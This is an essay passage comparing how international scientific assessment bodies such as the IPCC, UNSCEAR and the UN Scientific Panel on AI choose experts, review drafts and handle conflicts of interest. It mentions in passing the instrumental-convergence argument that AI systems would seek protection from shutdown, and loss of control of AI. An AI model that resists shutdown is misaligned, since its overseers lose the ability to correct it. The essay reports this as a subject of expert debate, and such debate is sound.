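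Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Some 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and a panel could reduce this by explaining them. The sample was small and consisted of people who chose to answer.

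Models have improved a great deal since these surveys, and the disagreement has continued. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quoted him, described predicting a catastrophe that soon as unusual even among those who fear AI most. Naam's article on the gap between tests and work appeared the same month. He and the people he criticises mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about what these imply for the next few years.

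Climate scientists now agree far more than AI researchers do. Mark Lynas and colleagues sampled 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and reported in 2021 that only four were sceptical of human-caused warming. But the IPCC started without that agreement. Its first report, in 1990, said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Agreement on the cause also did not settle how much warming carbon dioxide would produce. An American panel estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013.

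Bommasani cites the IPCC's record to argue that AI researchers should look for consensus despite their disagreements. He thinks the IPCC succeeds because its authors reach agreement by reasoning rather than voting, and use fixed terms for uncertainty where they can't agree. He is right that researchers can agree on some questions while disputing others. They can probably agree that a given model answers a given test's questions correctly 95% of the time, or that current safeguards sometimes fail. But climate scientists had physical laws that tied emissions to future warming. AI researchers have no comparable theory linking a model's size to what it will do in the world, so more data on today's models may only slowly narrow their disagreement about the future.

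### Few owners, and systems that help and harm

American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The supply chain is even more concentrated. The UN Panel reports that at several steps a single firm has 80% or more of the world market. These firms include the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC for making leading chips, and the American company Nvidia for designing AI chips.

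Responsibility for climate change is also concentrated, though less so. China and the United States together emit over two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But nearly every government has power stations, farms and forests to report on. Malawi's weather service can measure the country's rainfall without asking anybody, but its government can't inspect the model behind a chatbot that Malawian nurses use. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They therefore need an outside assessment more than they do for climate, and have less evidence of their own to challenge it.

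Most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, and economists have mainly studied large firms and formal jobs. The IPCC has a similar problem, because researchers have studied Europe's climate much more closely than central Africa's. With AI, the gap can also hide a danger, because models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

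The same AI systems also produce both benefits and risks. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help staff repair them or help a criminal break in. If developers let anyone download a model, a university in Nairobi can adapt it to Swahili and keep patients' records on its own computers, but the developers can no longer stop someone else from removing the model's safeguards.

Fossil fuels have also brought benefits, as developing countries have argued in climate talks for thirty years. But solar panels can power the same lamp and refrigerator as coal, so the IPCC can ask how to keep the benefit while removing the source of the harm. That is harder with AI when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. The 2008 agricultural assessment is a closer parallel, because the seeds that raised farmers' yields also made them dependent on a supplier.

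## Membership, review and neutrality compared across the bodies

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI, and experts disagree about what the rest of it means, so readers of an assessment have to trust the people who wrote and checked it. The seven bodies described so far choose and supervise their authors and reviewers in different ways.

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who controls the text | Who reviews drafts | Who approves it | Interests and industry | Cycle |
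|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected scientists, mainly from names that governments and observers put forward | Authors, but governments negotiate the summary | Any expert who registers, and governments | Governments, line by line for the summary | Confidential disclosure; company experts may be authors | 5–8 years |
| Ozone technology panel | Governments | The panel, by consensus, with minority views recorded | People the panel chooses | The panel | Yearly disclosure and withdrawal from some topics; company engineers are central | Up to 4 years |
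| UNSCEAR | 31 governments, one representative each | The committee's scientists | Governments | The committee | Many members come from nuclear or radiation agencies | Yearly sessions; a large report takes several years |
| Agricultural assessment | A bureau, half from governments and half from other groups | Authors, but governments negotiated the summaries | Anyone, through a public website | Governments, line by line | Companies had 6 of 60 bureau seats | Reported once, in 2008 |
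| IPBES | A panel of scientists oversees the choice | Authors, but governments negotiate the summary | Experts and governments | Governments | Conflict policy since 2015; company scientists helped write the first assessment | No fixed cycle; the first report took about 2 years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | The chair and the writers | Specialists, government nominees, companies and charities | No outside body | Few writers from industry; companies review drafts | 1 year, with shorter updates |
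| UN Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | The members themselves, for the first report | No outside body | Unpublished disclosure; company staff are members | 1 year, with briefs in between |

Only the IPCC and the two bodies modelled on it ask governments to approve the wording of their reports. Governments influence most of the others through appointments. They name the members of UNSCEAR and the ozone panel, and they voted on the list of members for the UN Panel. The International AI Safety Report is the exception, since governments neither choose its writers nor approve its text. That helps it publish quickly but also makes it easy for a government to disregard.

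### One finding under four procedures

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that current research does not allow "a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects". The Panel had good reason to be cautious. The forecasts it reviewed range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. The Panel also warned that some companies exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs, so even the record of recent job losses is unreliable.

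Admitting ignorance can still annoy people. A government that sells AI abroad might prefer the report to state that "there is no evidence that AI destroys jobs", while a trade union might want it to begin with the fall in employment among young American workers.

Under the IPCC's model, governments would approve the outline of an AI report by consensus, so a few of them could keep employment off the list of topics, although authors might find room for it under another heading. If the authors wrote a sentence about AI's effect on employment, reviewers could ask them to change it, and the authors could refuse if they gave a reason in writing. The sentence would then be fairly safe in the chapter, but any delegation could object to it in the summary. The authors could reject an unsupported rewording such as "AI has not affected employment", but they couldn't stop the plenary from deleting the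 sentence. Governments could also delay the entire report by failing to agree on a date, as they are doing now.

UNSCEAR avoids economic questions. If a committee on AI took them up under UNSCEAR's other rules, its scientists, one from each member country, would have to agree on the text at a yearly session. Governments could comment on the draft but not delete anything from it. A government could still send an economist who shared its views, and she could argue for a change or delay agreement until the following year. The General Assembly would receive the finished report without editing it. Misreading by the public might be a bigger problem than government influence. Readers could easily take a statement that research "does not yet show" an effect to mean that there is none, as many did with UNSCEAR's "no discernible increase" after Fukushima.

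The International AI Safety Report has a section on labour markets, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording. Several contributors were well qualified to criticise that section. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, among the senior advisers, and David Autor, a leading researcher on automation and jobs, among the informal reviewers. Acemoglu, Autor, a company or a government's nominee could persuade the writers to change the text, but none of them could force a change. A nominee who still objected could ask for a note of dissent. Outsiders would also find it hard to delay the report, because the team has worked to the date of the next AI summit, but the British government could delay it, since it provides most of the secretariat.

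The UN Panel's 40 members decide its wording among themselves. A working group would draft a sentence about employment, and every member could comment on it. Members who still disagreed could record a dissent but not veto the text, so a large enough majority could change the sentence or drop it. Governments would first see it at the same time as the public. The members include employees of companies that sell AI to employers, but no labour market specialist, so an unnoticed mistake may be a bigger danger than deliberate interference. The body of the Panel's July report said that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changed "roughly" to "over" and 1940 to 1945, and left out that the figure was for the United States. An outside economist would probably have caught these changes.

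This finding is an easy case because it doesn't oblige any government to act. If the sentence were instead "AI has reduced the hiring of young workers", delegates from countries promoting AI would have a reason to object, and the IPCC's procedure would be the most likely of the four to remove it from the summary. If the sentence survived, though, governments would find it harder to disown than if it appeared in any of the other reports.

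### Three meanings of neutrality

People call an assessment neutral when it makes no recommendations, when it treats competing views fairly, or when its writers have nothing to gain from the result. An assessment can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a professor with no ties to industry might campaign for a ban on self-driving lorries, and an engineer at a lorry manufacturer might write a fair account of the vehicles' accident record.

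The IPCC has the strongest protection against making recommendations, because the governments that approve its summary object to anything that sounds like an instruction. The two AI bodies have a similar rule against recommendations but must enforce it themselves, and both have sometimes given advice. UNSCEAR leaves other organisations to set dose limits. Governments wanted recommendations from the ozone technology panel, and asked it how many tonnes of methyl bromide each country's farmers should have.

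Fair treatment of competing views depends on who takes part and how minority opinions are handled. IPCC authors must describe both sides of a dispute if each has significant scientific support, and the ozone panel must record minority views. The AI Safety Report's writers must explain where experts disagree, but the chair decides which experts to appoint. The UN Panel allows dissent but doesn't report how many members doubted a given point. Syngenta walked out of the agricultural assessment even though companies and campaigners had equal numbers of seats on its bureau.

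None of the seven bodies ensures that everyone who shapes its text is free of conflicts of interest. The IPCC examines its authors' finances but not its delegates'. Many of UNSCEAR's scientists work for their governments' nuclear or radiation agencies. The AI Safety Report has few writers from AI companies, but its secretariat is mostly British, and in a foreword to the 2026 edition Britain's AI minister hopes that the report will "enable adoption".

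The ozone panel relies instead on members with conflicting interests to check one another's claims. This works less well if the companies want the same thing. Google, Meta and Microsoft compete for customers, but all three might prefer a report that makes light regulation look reasonable.

### Company staff as members

Experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets this rule in *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity*. The regulation allows up to 60 paid experts, and the Commission has now recruited 60. They serve for 24 months, which the Commission can renew, and publish declarations of interest.

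The Commission's draft of October 2024 was stricter and required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). That would have been hard to apply, because many AI specialists have a research grant from a company or shares in a former student's firm. The final rule concerns jobs and contracts, so a shareholder has to declare the interest but isn't automatically excluded. The definition of a provider includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge, so it could cover a university hospital with its own diagnostic software. The condition about affecting independence presumably lets the hospital's professors serve.

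At least six members of the UN Panel could not join the EU's panel while keeping their current jobs at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank and Multiverse Computing.

The EU has a strong reason to keep AI company employees off its expert panel, because the panel's decisions can have legal consequences. The experts can vote by simple majority to formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then investigate the company. Few people would trust an alert about an OpenAI model if Google employees had voted for it.

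The argument for admitting company staff is that they know things outsiders don't, as the engineers on the ozone panel showed. The EU's panel has less need for them because it has some legal access to companies' records. If a third of its experts support a request, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse, for example to protect trade secrets. The UN Panel cannot make such requests.

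Company members, though, probably do not make up for the UN Panel's lack of access. A Microsoft researcher on the Panel still has duties to Microsoft and can't simply hand over its unpublished test results. She can say whether a claim about how models are trained is plausible, but she could do that as a reviewer, without helping to decide the text. Companies reviewed the 2026 AI Safety Report in this way. The ozone panel's engineers did more than review because they had to work out together whether a replacement would succeed in a factory. An AI panel might need company members for a similar task, such as comparing safeguards that several firms have tried, but it needs them less when summarising published research.

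### Two reports, or one with a council

Pouget and colleagues doubted that a single body could be broad, fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. In August 2024, after a workshop with other specialists, they proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments as closely involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

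The scientists' report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates. They rated the OECD the most competent, but its members are mostly rich countries. The network of national AI safety institutes seemed the least exposed to political disputes, but it represented very few governments. The International Science Council did best on independence and global reach, but its resources were less certain. None of the three has taken over the report.

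Two international reports now exist, but not the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN Panel is led by scientists and reports every year, an arrangement they had advised against because they feared it might dilute the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement. The discussion of risk has not suffered much so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to losing control of AI. Its legitimacy is harder to judge. The General Assembly approved the Panel's members, but ministries did not have to study a draft and agree on a position, as they do for the IPCC. However, an intergovernmental panel might have produced nothing yet, given the IPCC's deadlock over dates, and Pouget and colleagues thought that copying the IPCC might prove too ambitious.

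The two AI reports share people, as Pouget and colleagues suggested. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, also a Panel member, was India's nominee for the 2025 Safety Report. The Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report on several important points. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN against relying too much on the Safety Report, because some governments might feel excluded and reject the result. The Panel has hundreds of other sources, but a government that distrusts Bengio would find him leading both assessments.

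*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a single body that includes both governments and scientists. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of them currently working for a government or a company, would write the yearly report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.

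Removing the finding on employment would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 votes, so a government that disliked it would need 26 allies. If it failed, it could publish its objection in a footnote under its own name. IPCC delegates usually avoid such footnotes, so the prospect of one might discourage weak objections.

However, the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states voting together could therefore block the report, and could use that power to bargain for changes they had been unable to win by vote. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen in that case. One remedy would be to publish the experts' version automatically after a deadline, with the objections attached.

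The membership rule is also a problem, because professors at public universities are government employees in some countries, and a strict reading would exclude many of the best candidates. Morse and colleagues are more flexible about the four working groups that would supply the committee with evidence. Each could include up to three experts with ties to industry or campaign groups. Companies would also have an advisory council, which could add a footnote to the annual report only if all its members agreed. Company staff could thus help collect the evidence but would not write the final report, which seems a better compromise than excluding them, as the EU does, or admitting them, as the UN Panel does.

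Parts of this plan exist. The Secretary-General proposes the UN Panel's experts, and governments approve them. The Panel has working groups, and its members can record a dissent. But governments have no council and no footnotes in which to record their objections, and company staff help write the main report.

### A conference, and a warning about pressure

Bommasani would leave governments out and start with the researchers. He distinguishes collecting evidence from reaching a consensus about it. He thinks the AI Safety Report did the first well and no organisation did the second, though he was writing before the UN Panel existed. He wants the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to pilot three schemes: a working group that meets throughout the year, a category for papers that try to settle disputed questions of AI policy, and public debates with a survey of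 researchers before and after.

Bommasani suggests starting with two questions. One is which tests of AI models count as the state of the art, since the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to use such tests. The other is whether regulators should identify risky models by the amount of computing used to train them. Both questions suit NeurIPS because its researchers design the tests and train the models. AI's effect on employment would suit it much less, since that is mainly a question for economists.

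A consensus from NeurIPS would also raise the problem of conflicts of interest again. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI companies for money and that many of its leaders and participants come from industry. He thinks it could handle these conflicts much as it does when reviewing papers. But the conference can't step aside from a question that affects its sponsors the way a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else. NeurIPS already publishes position papers, but it does not appear to have set up the working group.

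Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report similar worries from a workshop of 22 experts. The paper is about risk models, which estimate the likelihood and severity of harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Participants liked the idea of an IPCC-like body that would compare several independently built models and give governments an overall picture. Governments could have more confidence in the models if they gave similar answers despite different assumptions, and researchers could use any differences to see which assumptions mattered most.

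The workshop's participants also warned that governments with a stake in low estimates could put pressure on a body that works by consensus, as they had on the IPCC. For AI, the pressure would come from rival states and from developers who want their systems to look safe. Jackson and colleagues write that the IPCC has understated the pace of climate change compared with the higher projections, which is fair for sea level but not for temperature. The warning about developers does not depend on the IPCC's record, because developers clearly have a financial interest.

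Commercial pressure could also lead companies to understate some effects of AI and overstate others. A company might play down the chance that its model will help hackers while exaggerating how many office workers it can replace. Assessors who expected companies only to understate AI's effects could overestimate the number of jobs at risk.

Jackson and colleagues expect a body with broad participation to be more legitimate but slower to agree and easier to pressure, and a small expert body to be more effective but less trusted. They don't offer a finished design, but they recommend that no organisation help a developer with its risk model and later audit the same model. They also recommend that companies be able to report problems to a neutral organisation, as people in aviation report safety concerns to NASA rather than directly to the regulator.

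The EU's panel has some of the independence that the workshop wanted and a legal way to get company data. But it serves a regulator rather than the world's governments, and at least four-fifths of its experts must come from the EU or a few associated countries. In 2026 the AI Safety Report published scenarios and forecasts for 2030, a step towards comparing estimates. Neither international panel yet compares competing models of AI risk as the IPCC compares climate models.
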